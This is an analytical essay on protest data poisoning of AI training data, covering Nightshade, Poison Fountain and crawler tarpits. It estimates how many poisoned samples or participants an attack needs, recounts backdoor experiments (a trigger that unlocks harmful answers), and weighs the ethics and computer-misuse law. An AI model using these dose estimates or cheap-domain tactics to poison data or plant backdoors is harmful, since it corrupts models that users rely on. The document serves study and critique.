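This experiment is closer to Poison Fountain's method than the 250-document test is, because the falsehoods worked on ordinary questions, with no trigger. But they were concentrated on chosen medical topics. If a topic takes up 0.01% of a corpus, poison amounting to 0.001% of the corpus equals a tenth of everything the model reads about that topic. Nightshade exploits the same kind of sparsity in image training data. Poison Fountain spreads its mistakes over baseball, programming languages and much else, and the ones that Zhang and colleagues confirmed never recurred in their sample. A single mention of the "Fort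 Worth Astros" is far outnumbered by correct mentions of the Houston Astros.

The poisoned medical models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer could release one without noticing anything wrong, which makes the attack dangerous. The test results also mean that the models hadn't become worse in general. Protesters who planted false claims about one subject might damage a model's answers on that subject, but this is much less damage than Futurism described when it wrote of billion-dollar machines turned into "malfunctioning messes".

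Oermann's team also checked trained models' answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. The method suits a field with well-organised facts, but it would be harder to apply to everything that Poison Fountain covers.

### Faulty code

The poisoning attacks on code models that Zhang and colleagues cite are poor evidence for what Poison Fountain's code would do to a model. In the attack they ran through the filters, every poisoned file pushes a code-completion model towards the same insecure coding practice, chosen by the attacker. Poison Fountain's bugs are unrelated to one another, so its files would probably affect the model less than the same number of files that all contained one mistake.

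Scattered bugs might still make a model slightly more error-prone in general. If a model is trained on enough code that mishandles empty values, it may write code that does the same. But people already publish a lot of buggy code, so a protest matters only to the extent that it makes the overall mixture worse. Zhang and colleagues checked Poison Fountain's code by hand but not ordinary code from GitHub, so the difference in defect rates is unknown. That difference would matter more to a model's developer than Poison Fountain's defect rate alone.

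Developers can also correct some bad coding habits after pretraining by running the model's programs and rewarding it only when they work. This would discourage swapping branches, but it would help less with bugs that the tests don't cover or with security holes in programs that otherwise run normally.

### Model collapse

Some supporters of tarpits hope to hasten "model collapse", a decline that can occur when developers train each new model on the output of the previous one. The usual explanation is that each generation reproduces common patterns better than rare ones, so the rare ones gradually disappear. Ru and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one led by Shumailov and the other by Seddik, that showed such training can cause collapse.

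Nepenthes and iocaine don't create this loop. Their Markov chains imitate text the site owner chooses, such as Homer or Orwell, and use nothing from an AI company's model. Ru and colleagues' results are also evidence against the idea that nonsense causes collapse. They write that longer training on low-quality or model-written text typically makes a model worse, but their own models kept improving even when a fifth of the data was noise.

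AI Labyrinth fits the theory better, since a language model writes its pages. Any pages that entered training data would add to the machine-written text that later models learn from. But the web already contains plenty of such text from people who aren't protesting, and AI Labyrinth's pages would have to make up a noticeable share of the total to make a difference.

A model can train on machine-written text without being ruined by it. Some developers train on machine-rewritten web pages that are meant to keep the meaning of the human originals. Developers can also keep older human-written text in the training data, so that each new model doesn't depend only on its predecessor's output. These practices should weaken the feedback loop between models, but they wouldn't remove mistakes that earlier models had made in fluent text.

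### No test on the tools' own output

Nobody appears to have trained a model on text or code from Poison Fountain, Nepenthes or iocaine and measured the effect. Zhang and colleagues cite only other researchers' attacks as evidence about effects on models.

Such a test looks feasible. Researchers could train matched pairs of models, as Halder and colleagues did, but replace their poison with protest text. Nepenthes can generate as many pages as researchers want. Testing Poison Fountain would take longer, because the 2,000 documents that Zhang and colleagues collected are too few. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make up less than 0.02% of the training data for even the smallest model in the 250-document experiment. Researchers could collect more from the project's server over time.

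Perplexity on clean text might reveal damage from Markov nonsense, but it could easily miss Poison Fountain's effects, since a model can predict ordinary text well and still give the wrong version number or swap two branches in a program. Researchers would need to ask the models factual questions and run the code the models write. They would also need to compare the poisoned models with ones trained on the same amount of ordinary documentation and code, because Poison Fountain's text might change a model simply by making its training data more technical.

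## Estimates of how many samples and participants are needed

Research on poisoning has produced two very different estimates of how much material a protest needs. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, regardless of how much clean text they used in training. Shan and colleagues found that a Nightshade attack needs about two poisoned images for every hundred clean images of the attacked concept. The size of an effective protest depends on whether attacking its target requires a fixed number of poisoned samples or a number that grows with the clean data.

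### Fixed numbers and proportions

A backdoor's trigger appears only in the poisoned samples, so doubling the corpus adds no examples that contradict them. An ordinary concept such as "dog" also appears in clean pictures, which counteract the poison by teaching the model what dogs look like. Doubling the dataset roughly doubles the number of those pictures, so an attacker needs more poisoned ones to have the same effect.

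Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, an open chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on how they are spread across training batches. Training processes data in batches and adjusts the model after each one. When the team packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the hidden behaviour. Protesters would rarely have this problem, since their pages would be scattered through a corpus.

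Some attacks without a trigger also compete with little clean text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers made models favour one product over another, or one factual answer over another, for any user who asked about that comparison. If only a few hundred web pages compare the two products, a small campaign could publish more. The number of poisoned pages needed still depends on the amount of clean text, but only on clean text about that comparison.

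### Planting and erasing a signal

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be to steer a model that a company trains on everybody's data. In their theory, each person supplies one example with features and a label, such as a résumé and the skills it shows. A share α of the people join the group and change their examples according to an agreed plan. The company then trains a classifier on the changed and unchanged examples together.

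A group plants a signal by adding something distinctive to its members' features and attaching the label it wants the model to learn. Its success rate S is the share of cases in which the model gives that label when the signal is present. For a model that makes the best possible predictions from its data, Hardt and colleagues prove that

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · Δ · ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. Δ measures how strongly that data favours some other label, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete agreement on the other label). If one ordinary example in 10,000 carries the signal, Δ is 1, and one person in 1,000 joins, the formula gives 1 − 999 × 1 × 0.0001, so the group succeeds at least 90% of the time.

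The table shows the share of people that guarantees 90% success when Δ is 1.

| Ordinary data that already carries the signal | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| None | Any size |
| 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% |
| All of it | 91% |

The top row corresponds to a backdoor. Its entry is "any size" because the theory assumes that the company has unlimited data and learns every pattern in it. The theory therefore explains why the share doesn't matter for a unique trigger, but it can't predict that the number of samples needed will be 250.

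Someone who wants chatbots to answer ordinary questions badly is closer to the bottom row, because almost all text carries the "signal" and most of it supports the right answers. The guarantee then requires the group to outnumber nearly everyone else. These sizes are sufficient, but a smaller group may also succeed. For a concept that covers 0.1% of a dataset, the guarantee requires about ten times as many poisoned examples as clean ones, whereas Nightshade needed about a fiftieth as many. The theory concerns classifiers and counts every example equally, while Nightshade attacks image generators with samples chosen to push the model consistently in one direction.

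Erasing a signal means making a model ignore some feature. Video makers might want a platform to stop using length when it ranks their work, for example. Members leave their features unchanged and replace their labels with whatever label would be most likely if nobody could see the unwanted feature. The guarantee becomes

S ≥ 1 − 2 · ((1 − α) / α) · τ − ε / ((1 − ε) · α)

where τ measures how much the feature reveals about the label, and ε measures how far the model falls short of the best possible predictions. Even if the feature reveals nothing, so that τ is 0, an ε of 1% means that the group needs about 10% of all participants for a 90% guarantee. A group planting a unique signal doesn't have this problem, because the model's imperfections drop out of the formula when ξ is 0.

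Erasing also takes more coordination, because the members have to know which label is most likely without the feature, and no individual has enough data to work that out. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) describes how a large enough group can pool its members' data to estimate that label.

### The résumé experiment

To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues used nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They fine-tuned a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten computing skills each person had, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with different groups and settings. The group's signal was an uncommon small dash, usually inserted after every 20th word.

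In one version, members could change both the text of their résumés and the skills listed for them. The group controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. In the other version, members could change only the text, and only people who already had the chosen skill took part. They succeeded once about 10% of the people with that skill had joined. That was roughly 250 résumés for database administrators, 500 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers, who made up half the dataset.

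Even these larger groups only got the chosen skill onto the model's list of predictions, and couldn't reliably make it the top one. The group did much better when the researchers replaced some of the other labels in the dataset with random ones, because the messier data favored other answers less strongly. Longer training also helped the group, while the spacing of the dashes hardly mattered.

An illustrator is in much the same position as the freelancers who could change only their text, since she can alter her picture but a developer's captioning model may write the caption. The two cases differ once the trained model is in use. The researchers inserted the dash into every résumé they tested, and a freelancer can put it in her own résumé and benefit from it. Someone asking an image generator for a dragon has no reason to include a protester's signal, so Nightshade targets the word "dragon"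 itself.

### How many artists it would take to poison "dragon"

According to Shan and colleagues, the word "dragon" appears in 0.049% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic. Captions about dragons and closely related things make up 0.104% of the dataset's 600 million image-caption pairs, or 624,000 pairs. If an attack needs poisoned images equal to 2% of those pairs, 12,480 have to end up in the training data.

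If a tenth of the treated pictures survive crawling and filtering, about 2,500 artists would have to upload 50 treated pictures of dragons each, or 124,800 in total. If only 1% survive, it would take about 25,000 artists uploading 50 each. The table repeats the calculation for other concepts the team measured.

| Concept | Related clean pairs | Poisoned pairs needed | Artists needed if 10% survive | Artists needed if 1% survive |
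|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 | 290 | 2,900 |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,320 | 860 | 8,600 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Night | 10.1 million | 202,800 | 41,000 | 410,000 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 393,600 | 79,000 | 790,000 |

"Portrait" appears in 0.17% of captions, but its related captions cover 3.28% of the dataset, so poisoning it would take more than 30 times as many artists as poisoning "dragon". A narrower target would take far fewer. For a cartoon character with 10,000 related pictures, 200 poisoned ones would be enough, or 40 artists at a 10% survival rate. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could treat its own pictures of Cinderella. A studio that publishes many of the pictures of a character wouldn't need outside help.

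The survival rates are assumptions, since nobody appears to have measured how many Nightshade pictures reach a real training set. They could easily be too high. If a developer ran a detector that caught 99.98% of treated pictures, as LightShed did in tests, about 1.2 million artists would have to upload 62 million dragon pictures to get 12,480 through.

The 2% figure is also uncertain. Shan and colleagues measured it on a model they trained from scratch on a million pairs, and these estimates apply it to a dataset 600 times as large. It may be too low even for the small model, which had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs per concept. Two percent of that is 45, but in the main tests, 50 samples had a success rate of about 70–80%, and 200 samples reached 96% on this model. A 90% success rate may therefore have needed poison samples equal to between 2% and 9% of the related clean data.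 At 9%, poisoning "dragon" would take about 11,000 artists instead of 2,500.

Poisoning seems to take fewer pictures when a trained model is being updated, since about 100 poisoned pictures were enough in an update of 100,000 pairs. The models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pictures, but this earlier training gave little protection.

But poisoned pictures are also less likely to be in a small update. If a developer draws 100,000 pairs at random from a pool of 600 million, each picture has a one in 6,000 chance of being chosen. Artists would need 600,000 treated dragon pictures in the pool for 100 to be chosen, nearly 50 times as many as they would need if the developer trained on the whole pool. A small update helps them only if it draws heavily on the places where they post, as it might if a developer wanted recent fantasy art.

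Damaging a whole base model would take a much larger protest. The attack on 250 concepts poisoned an update to SDXL, whereas similar damage to the small model the team trained from scratch took 500 concepts. At 100 samples per concept, that is 50,000 poisoned pictures for a million clean ones, or 5%. The same ratio for 600 million pairs would require 30 million surviving pictures. At 50 pictures per artist, that means 6 million artists if 10% of the pictures survive and 60 million if 1% do.

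### Whether independent artists add to each other's effect

All these estimates assume that the artists attack the same concept in the same way. Nightshade requires choosing, for each picture, a concept to attack and a wrong concept, called the destination, to replace it with. In the experiments, the team picked a random destination for each attacked concept and used it for every sample of that concept. If "dragon" became "bicycle", all the dragon samples pushed the model towards bicycles.

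Shan and colleagues do not explain in the paper how the released program makes these choices for artists who have never met. If it always paired "dragon" with the same destination, the samples from 2,500 strangers would all count toward that destination. If it chose evenly and at random among 20 destinations, each would receive about a twentieth of the samples. At a 10% survival rate, giving any one destination its full 12,480 samples would take about 50,000 artists instead of 2,500.

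That is probably the worst case, because artists may be happy with any result that ruins the dragons. In the team's tests, a model's pictures often became unusable before they started showing the destination concept. Among pictures that still showed the right concept, human judges considered only 40% usable after 25 poisoned samples and only 20% after 50. But these samples all shared a destination too, so the tests don't measure how badly a mixture would damage the model. A mixture would probably do less damage, since Nightshade relies on consistent samples.

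Artists who choose different targets interfere with each other less. The team poisoned "dog" and "fantasy art" in the same model, and a prompt that contained both produced a cat in an impressionist style. Artists with closely related targets may help each other. After 100 poisoned samples targeted one concept, prompts for the most closely related concepts failed 76% of the time, while prompts for distant concepts failed 5% of the time, about as often as in a clean model.

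*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends theoretical work on single groups to several groups acting on the same model. The goals it covers include "unplanting", or breaking a model's association between a signal and a label. The guarantee for each group includes a term for the effect of the other groups, which disappears when there is only one group.

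*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* recommends that a group with this goal use some of its members' data to find the most likely alternative label, and then have every member promote that label. For artists, this might mean turning dragons into dinosaurs, which a model already partly confuses with them, rather than into bicycles, which would do more harm but might need more pictures. Shan and colleagues propose a simple form of coordination, in which content owners agree on shared terms such as "mermaid".

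### How many pages it would take to poison a text corpus

According to Souly and colleagues, earlier poisoning research often assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, or 15 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. This is roughly 36,000 times as much text as the 250 documents that planted a backdoor, which contained about 420,000 tokens altogether.

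The table compares several doses tested in the laboratory. The last column assumes that 3% of pages survive filtering, which is the share of archived Nepenthes maze pages that survived a copy of FineWeb's pipeline. Fluent text might survive several times as often.

| Dose | Surviving pages needed | Pages a crawler has to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents with a trigger | 250 | 8,300 |
| 0.001% of the corpus, as in the study of medical falsehoods | 150,000 | 5 million |
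| 0.1% of the corpus | 15 million | 500 million |
| 5% of the corpus, as in a test of random text | 750 million | 25 billion |

The largest dose raised a small model's prediction error by only about 0.2%, so protesters trying to degrade a model with nonsense probably need far more pages than those spreading falsehoods about a single subject.

Generating the pages is easy. Silvers's server answered a billion requests in five months. At that rate, it could supply 15 million pages in a little over two days and 500 million in 75 days. The number of participants needed therefore depends mostly on how many pages developers collect and keep from each site.

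OpenAI's GPTBot took about 150 million pages from Silvers's site. If it collected and stored as many pages from each Nepenthes maze, and 3% survived, four mazes would be enough to reach 0.1% of the corpus. But Common Crawl captured only 511 pages from the public Nepenthes maze in six months. At that rate, it would take about a million such mazes to supply the same amount of text to a developer who relied on Common Crawl.

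A developer whose crawler collects very many pages from one site can still easily limit how many go into the corpus. If the limit is 10,000 pages per site, 15 million pages have to come from at least 1,500 sites. If it is 1,000, they have to come from at least 15,000 sites. A protester could register many domains, but a developer could count all the domains on one server as one site.

Duplicate removal would reduce the total further. Silvers assembled his pages from ready-made pieces, so a filter for near-duplicates would probably discard many of them, even though each had a different address. Poison Fountain's pages are rarely duplicates, but they all come from one generator, so a single detector could remove every participating site's pages.

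### How many people take part

Many people have at least shown interest in the image tools. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. By June 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's announcement about LightShed, *Light in the darkness* (2025).

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people take part, and a worse one of how many poisoned pictures end up in training sets. One person may download several versions or install the program on two computers. Others may try it once and give up because processing is slow. In the paper's tests, each picture took an average of 94 seconds on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, or about 78 minutes for 50. The combined download figure also includes Glaze, which barely affects base models. When Shan and colleagues tried to use Glaze's method for a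 Nightshade-style attack, they needed 800 samples per concept, about as many as with plain mislabelling.

Suppose, generously, that the first 250,000 downloads of Nightshade all went to different artists and that each artist posted 50 treated pictures. If 10% of those 12.5 million pictures reached training, the resulting 1.25 million would make up about 0.2% of a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic. If the artists' subjects matched those in the dataset, treated pictures would also make up about 0.2% of each concept's images, a tenth of the 2% needed. Reaching 2% for every concept would take 2.4 million artists.

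However, dragons are probably more common in artists' work than on the average web page. If one in every hundred of those 12.5 million pictures showed a dragon, 12,500 treated dragons would reach training, almost exactly the number needed. If the generous assumptions held and the artists' destinations matched, a protest of this size could plausibly poison a few subjects popular with illustrators, but it would not affect most other concepts.

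Zhang and colleagues found much less activity on Reddit. The 3,312 posts they studied about actions against AI came from 2,464 accounts. Nearly half the posts were in general AI communities, and most of those were about detecting AI-written text, which is unrelated to poisoning. Data poisoning accounted for 151 posts (4.6%), but the team counted most posts about Nightshade as image protection instead. The posts mentioned Nightshade 465 times, so counting all of those as poisoning would raise the share to at most 19%.

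Most of these posts don't show that anybody used a tool. In anti-AI communities, 58.8% of posts about altering images, poisoning data or trapping crawlers only discussed the tools, while 30.7% recommended using one. Of 465 whole threads about nine tools, 57 contained a claim to have deployed one. The nine include Glaze and GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, so only some of these claims concern poisoning. Including users outside Reddit would raise the number, but nobody appears to have counted them.

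### Why people might leave it to others

Economists have long argued that people tend not to join a collective effort if they will benefit from it anyway. Hardt and colleagues apply this idea to their theory. Suppose that joining costs c, members receive a benefit equal to the group's success S, and everyone else receives a fraction γ of that benefit. A self-interested person joins only if

S > c / (1 − γ)

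If the burden of joining equals 5% of the benefit of complete success and outsiders get 90% of what members get, the group has to be at least half successful before anyone has a selfish reason to join. Past that point, everyone has a reason to join and the group can sustain itself. Hardt and colleagues suggest that somebody could pay people to join until the group gets there.

Nightshade's larger goal of pushing companies to license art looks worse by this measure, because artists who never used it would benefit almost as much as those who did. With γ at 99% and the same cost, the threshold is five times complete success, which no group can reach. Glaze is easier to justify out of self-interest, because it mainly protects the artist who uses it.

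The 250,000 downloads in five days suggest that many people don't calculate this way. Some want to express anger, or to keep their own pictures out of training even if it changes nothing for anyone else. A tarpit can also benefit its owner by keeping crawlers away from the real pages. These motives may sustain a protest, but they don't encourage people to target the same concept or plant the same false claim.

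### What one attacker could do

One person with a little money might achieve more than a large crowd. The $60 purchase of expired domains that Zhang and colleagues mention comes from a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues. It would have given the buyer control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

If dragons make up the same share of LAION-400M as of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "dragon" there would take about 8,300 poisoned images. About 1,700 artists could supply that many if 10% of their poisoned images survive, and the buyer would seem to have almost five times as many images as she needs.

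But the buyer controls only the pictures, while the captions are already in the dataset. If the captions on her domains are typical, only about 40 of the 40,000 concern dragons. She could search the list for expired domains with more suitable captions, or buy far more domains. At the same rate, covering 2% of the whole dataset would cost about $12,000, though she would probably run out of cheap domains first.

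Developers who replace old captions with machine-written ones make her task easier. She could put a treated picture of a dragon at each of the 40,000 addresses, and the captioning model would label most of them as dragons. At 94 seconds each, the pictures would take about six weeks to compute on one graphics card. So many new dragons suddenly appearing on a few domains might attract attention. A detector such as LightShed would also catch nearly all of them, as it would if the pictures came from thousands of separate artists.

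Text corpora have similar weak points. Carlini and colleagues also estimated, according to Souly and colleagues, that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it appears in training data. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. By comparison, 500 million captured tarpit pages would make up 0.1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, or a little over a third of that share. Altering Wikipedia has this advantage because developers value its text and are unlikely to filter much of it out.

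## Arguments and law on whether the poisoning is justified

A good argument for letting an illustrator run her own painting through Nightshade may not justify altering Wikipedia to damage a model. Altering Wikipedia would also mislead the people who read it, whereas the painting misleads no one who looks at it and affects a model only if a developer trains on it.

### Self-defence and deterrence

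Artists mainly argue that they have no other way to refuse. In a statement in Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI*, Nightshade's makers call opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable" and say that model trainers have disregarded them. Yacura (2024), in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, notes that OpenAI's opt-out form covers only future datasets and that artists can't use it unless they know it exists.

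Self-defence normally allows only the force needed to stop the attack. Glaze stays well within that limit because it only spoils imitations of the artist who used it. Nightshade is harder to defend this way because a model that draws cats when asked for dogs also fails customers who never scraped anything. Its supporters can answer that the developer chose to train on the picture. A developer who doesn't use the picture suffers no harm, and one who buys a licence can get the untreated original from the artist.

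That answer is weaker when whoever copies the picture has some right to do so. EU copyright law, for example, lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and the owner can't opt out. A university lab that downloads a Nightshade picture under this rule gets the same poison as a company that ignored the artist's wishes.

Zhao's deterrence argument, as he told Scientific American, is that slower or costlier training could theoretically push companies to pay for images instead of cleaning scraped ones. This works only if treated pictures are common and expensive to filter out, and the near-perfect detector that Foerster's team built suggests filtering is inexpensive. Payment also wouldn't satisfy the artists who don't want their work in a model at any price. Zhao told Communications of the ACM that artists had described "a loss of identity"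 as well as of income.

Such artists could withhold their work instead. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, distinguishes these "data strikes" from poisoning and notes that fan fiction writers have tried both, some by taking stories offline and others by deliberately writing sexually explicit ones to poison the data. A strike harms no third party, but an illustrator who finds clients through an online portfolio may lose income if she takes it down.

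### The comparison with civil disobedience

Three Monash University academics compared data poisoning to civil disobedience in The Conversation in April 2026, in an article that Stuff also published as *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026). They argue that poisoning may be ethical if AI companies violate rights such as privacy, copyright and safe work with the state's approval. Their precedents include Rosa Parks, whose refusal to give up her bus seat led to a 13-month boycott, and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. They also quote the philosopher John Rawls, who considered civil disobedience a stabilising force in a constitutional system even though it is illegal by definition.

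Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience are stricter than the article suggests. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes it as breaking the law publicly, nonviolently and conscientiously to try to change a law or policy, while being willing to accept the legal consequences. He thinks it is usually justified only against a clear and serious injustice, after normal appeals have failed.

Parks refused in front of the driver and the other passengers, and the police arrested her. Nightshade's makers have been fairly open, since they published their method and warned four large companies in advance. But a treated picture damages a model only if the developer doesn't notice the treatment. If an artist labeled her pictures as treated, developers would probably skip them. That would suit an artist who only wants her work left out of training, but it wouldn't damage a model. Poison Fountain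 states its purpose publicly, but its founders are anonymous and its text reaches crawlers from other people's addresses.

Anonymity also makes it hard to accept punishment. The founders may have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially if they do work for AI companies, but nobody can hold them to account. There appears to have been no prosecution, so it isn't clear what any of these protesters would do if they faced one. An artist who alters her own picture probably breaks no law. If so, her protest is closer to a boycott than to civil disobedience, and it needs less justification.

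There is some evidence that the protesters are not simply hostile. Zhang and colleagues found that people who posted about actions against AI were less likely to post abuse than other members of the same Reddit community. But this finding concerns their language, and is only weak evidence about whether their actions are conscientious in Rawls's sense.

The comparison is weakest on proportion. The Monash academics mention mass unemployment, election integrity and child abuse as harms that could justify poisoning. These harms are serious enough, but a protest also needs some prospect of reducing the harm it opposes, and a false fact about baseball does not make elections safer. Their article also overstates the power of poisoning. It claims that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size, but the experiment planted a backdoor that did not affect ordinary answers. Xe Iaso,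 whose software company sells a different defence against crawlers, compares poisoning to peeing in the sea, according to heise online's *Like peeing in the sea*. She also objects to the resources it uses.

Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a Polish reply to the Monash article, doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. He argues that AI's growing capability is what threatens creative jobs, and that protecting a few pictures doesn't make AI less capable. In his view, an effective attack would have to make AI useless in at least some critical applications. Such an attack would hurt far more people than just AI executives. In this respect, it is more like the salt in the sugar bowl than Rosa Parks's protest, because a guest drinks the salted coffee, not the hotel's owner.

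### Harm to artists and the public

The tools may harm the artists who use them. Like Hönig and colleagues, Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* warns that people who would otherwise have kept their art offline may post it because they trust Glaze and Nightshade. Others can remove the protection, so that art could still be used for training. The tools can also be slow; Zakuga told Scientific American that cloaking one image can take hours.

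One reply is that the tools matter because they help artists organise. According to Brown Political Review, Jingna Zhang, the founder of the art platform Cara, values Glaze less as self-protection than as a "very first step" towards a joint effort to give artists useful tools. That may well be true, but it is little comfort to an artist whose style somebody has copied from a protected picture. The Glaze team has a better reply, that it tells users about the program's limits, but this holds only if users read the warnings.

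Poisoning could also harm people who never scraped a website, such as a clerk whose payroll program loses data because a model wrote it badly. The Monash academics concede that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoned answers could add to the harms the protest opposes. Supporters of Poison Fountain can reply that models write faulty code anyway, that the companies selling them are responsible for checking them, and that nobody has shown protest text harming a released model.

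The last of these replies is of limited help to the protesters, because poison too weak to hurt users is probably also too weak to put pressure on developers. Protesters can avoid this problem only if the developer notices the damage before releasing the model, so that it harms the company instead of users. Nightshade has some chance of this, because it is easy to see when a model draws a cat instead of a dog. Poison Fountain's swapped branches and false version numbers are much harder to notice, so any effect they have is more likely to reach the public.

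Training a model on bad code can affect more than its programming. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing vulnerabilities, and the model then gave unsafe answers to questions unrelated to code. Every example in that small fine-tuning dataset trained the model to write insecure code, so scattered bugs in a huge pretraining corpus would probably do much less. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that the harm would be limited to one subject.

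Researchers who study poisoning can avoid this risk. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether poisoned datasets could lead AI systems to produce fraudulent science. The study kept its data off the public internet and behind a password, which it calls the only ethical way to run a realistic test. A site owner who passes on Poison Fountain's text puts it on the public internet and can't recall it after an archive has copied it.

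### Harm to open research and smaller developers

Common Crawl has already stored hundreds of pages from the Nepenthes maze, so anyone who studies the web with its archive now has them. The quantities are so small that few researchers would notice. Site owners can keep poisoned pages out of the archive by barring crawlers from them in robots.txt, which Common Crawl's crawler obeyed when Liu's team tested it. They should keep the pages away from search engines too, because people who use those to find a site have done nothing to its owner.

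In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), Mike Masnick argues that restricting web access to hurt AI companies will concentrate power in the largest of them. He is writing about blocking and tolls, but the point also applies to poisoning. A company worth billions can build a detector for poisoned data or buy licences, while a university lab may have to train on whatever it can download. Masnick also doubts that licensing would pay most people much. He thinks Techdirt's more than 80,000 articles are probably worth very little to a model that learns from billions of pieces of content.

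An artist could answer that a small developer has no more right to her work than a large one. Glaze is mainly aimed at people with a home computer and 20 of her pictures. She might add that free scraping also favours the companies with the most computing power, so leaving the web open to them hasn't kept competition equal.

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) warns that companies and governments can use defences against poisoning to suppress dissent and obstruct people who investigate machine-learning systems. For instance, a developer that blocks whole sites to keep out poison might also exclude the site owners' writing about AI from its training data.

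### Asking for consent and trying to stop AI

A company can give most artists what they want by leaving their pictures out of its training data or paying for them. A company has no similar way to satisfy Poison Fountain. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's members think regulation alone can't solve the problem because AI is already so widely available. Civil disobedience in Rawls's sense is meant to persuade a majority to change the rules, and the member who called the project a weapon seems to have given up on persuasion.

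Poison Fountain's members would still consider a developer that trained only on licensed text a legitimate target, so they can't justify the project by appealing to consent. They have to argue that machine intelligence endangers humanity and that their poison reduces the danger. Even someone who accepts the first claim has reason to doubt the second, because successful poisoning might make models less reliable without making them less widespread.

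The two protests also differ in who is responsible for the material. An illustrator knows what is in her picture and decides where to post it. A site owner who relays Poison Fountain passes on text that a stranger's program generated a moment earlier, usually without reading it, so the owner probably wouldn't know if a page contained a dangerous error about medicine.

### Computer-misuse law in Britain

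No court in the United States, the United Kingdom or Germany appears to have ruled on whether someone may serve false content to AI crawlers from their own website. The Monash academics call the legal position of individual poisoners unclear. Lawyers and legislators have paid more attention to how buyers and providers of AI systems should protect themselves. Penningtons Manches Cooper advises companies that buy AI systems to demand warranties about the data, and the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to guard against poisoning where appropriate.

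In Britain, section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to knowingly do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, if the person intends to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. The impairment can be temporary, the intention doesn't have to concern any particular computer, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Poison Fountain's promise to "inflict damage" would make intent fairly easy to prove. It is harder to say whether answering a crawler's request is unauthorised.

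The closest English case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), is about email. A teenager had bombarded a former employer's server with messages, more than 500,000 of them according to Pinsent Masons' *Appeals court says denial of service is a crime*. A district judge dismissed the charge because the purpose of an email server is to receive email. The High Court disagreed, holding that the owner of an open server may have consented to messages he merely doesn't want, but not to a quantity likely to overwhelm it. SCL's *Denial of Service Attacks* recounts the court's analogy with a householder, who accepts letters but does not agree to have his letterbox choked with rubbish.

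A tarpit's owner is in a better position than Lennon. Lennon sent messages that nobody had asked for, whereas a crawler requests every page it receives and its operator can stop it at any time. A robots.txt file that forbids crawlers from entering the tarpit would help the owner further, since the crawler would then have entered against instructions. But a prosecutor could argue that an operator who agrees to receive whatever is on the web, good or bad, hasn't agreed to receive pages designed to sabotage its models. *Lennon* allows that argument because it treats implied consent as limited.

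The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance cites a case in which a computer recorded information as coming from one person when it came from another. The court held that this impaired the reliability of the data. False statements in a training corpus might do the same, but a court would probably look for something more, such as a plan to corrupt a particular system. If publishing a falsehood that a computer later stores were enough, much ordinary web publishing would be at legal risk.

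The script Nagy sent to freeze crawlers' browsers looks riskier than any false page. It interferes directly with a computer's operation, and, by his own account, that computer may belong to someone who doesn't know it is infected.

People who build the tools commit a separate offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, if they supply a program believing it is likely to be used for computer misuse. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the maker developed the program solely to commit an offence and whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes. Both factors would weigh against prosecuting the makers of Glaze. The case against the makers of Poison Fountain would be stronger, but only if serving its output is an offence.

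### American and German law

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes more than unauthorised access, the offence it is best known for. The text on GovInfo also covers anyone who knowingly transmits information or code and thereby intentionally causes damage "without authorization" to a protected computer. A crawler trap doesn't access anyone's computer, but a poisoned model might count as damage, which the statute defines broadly as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The defence would be much the same as in Britain, that the crawler requested the page.

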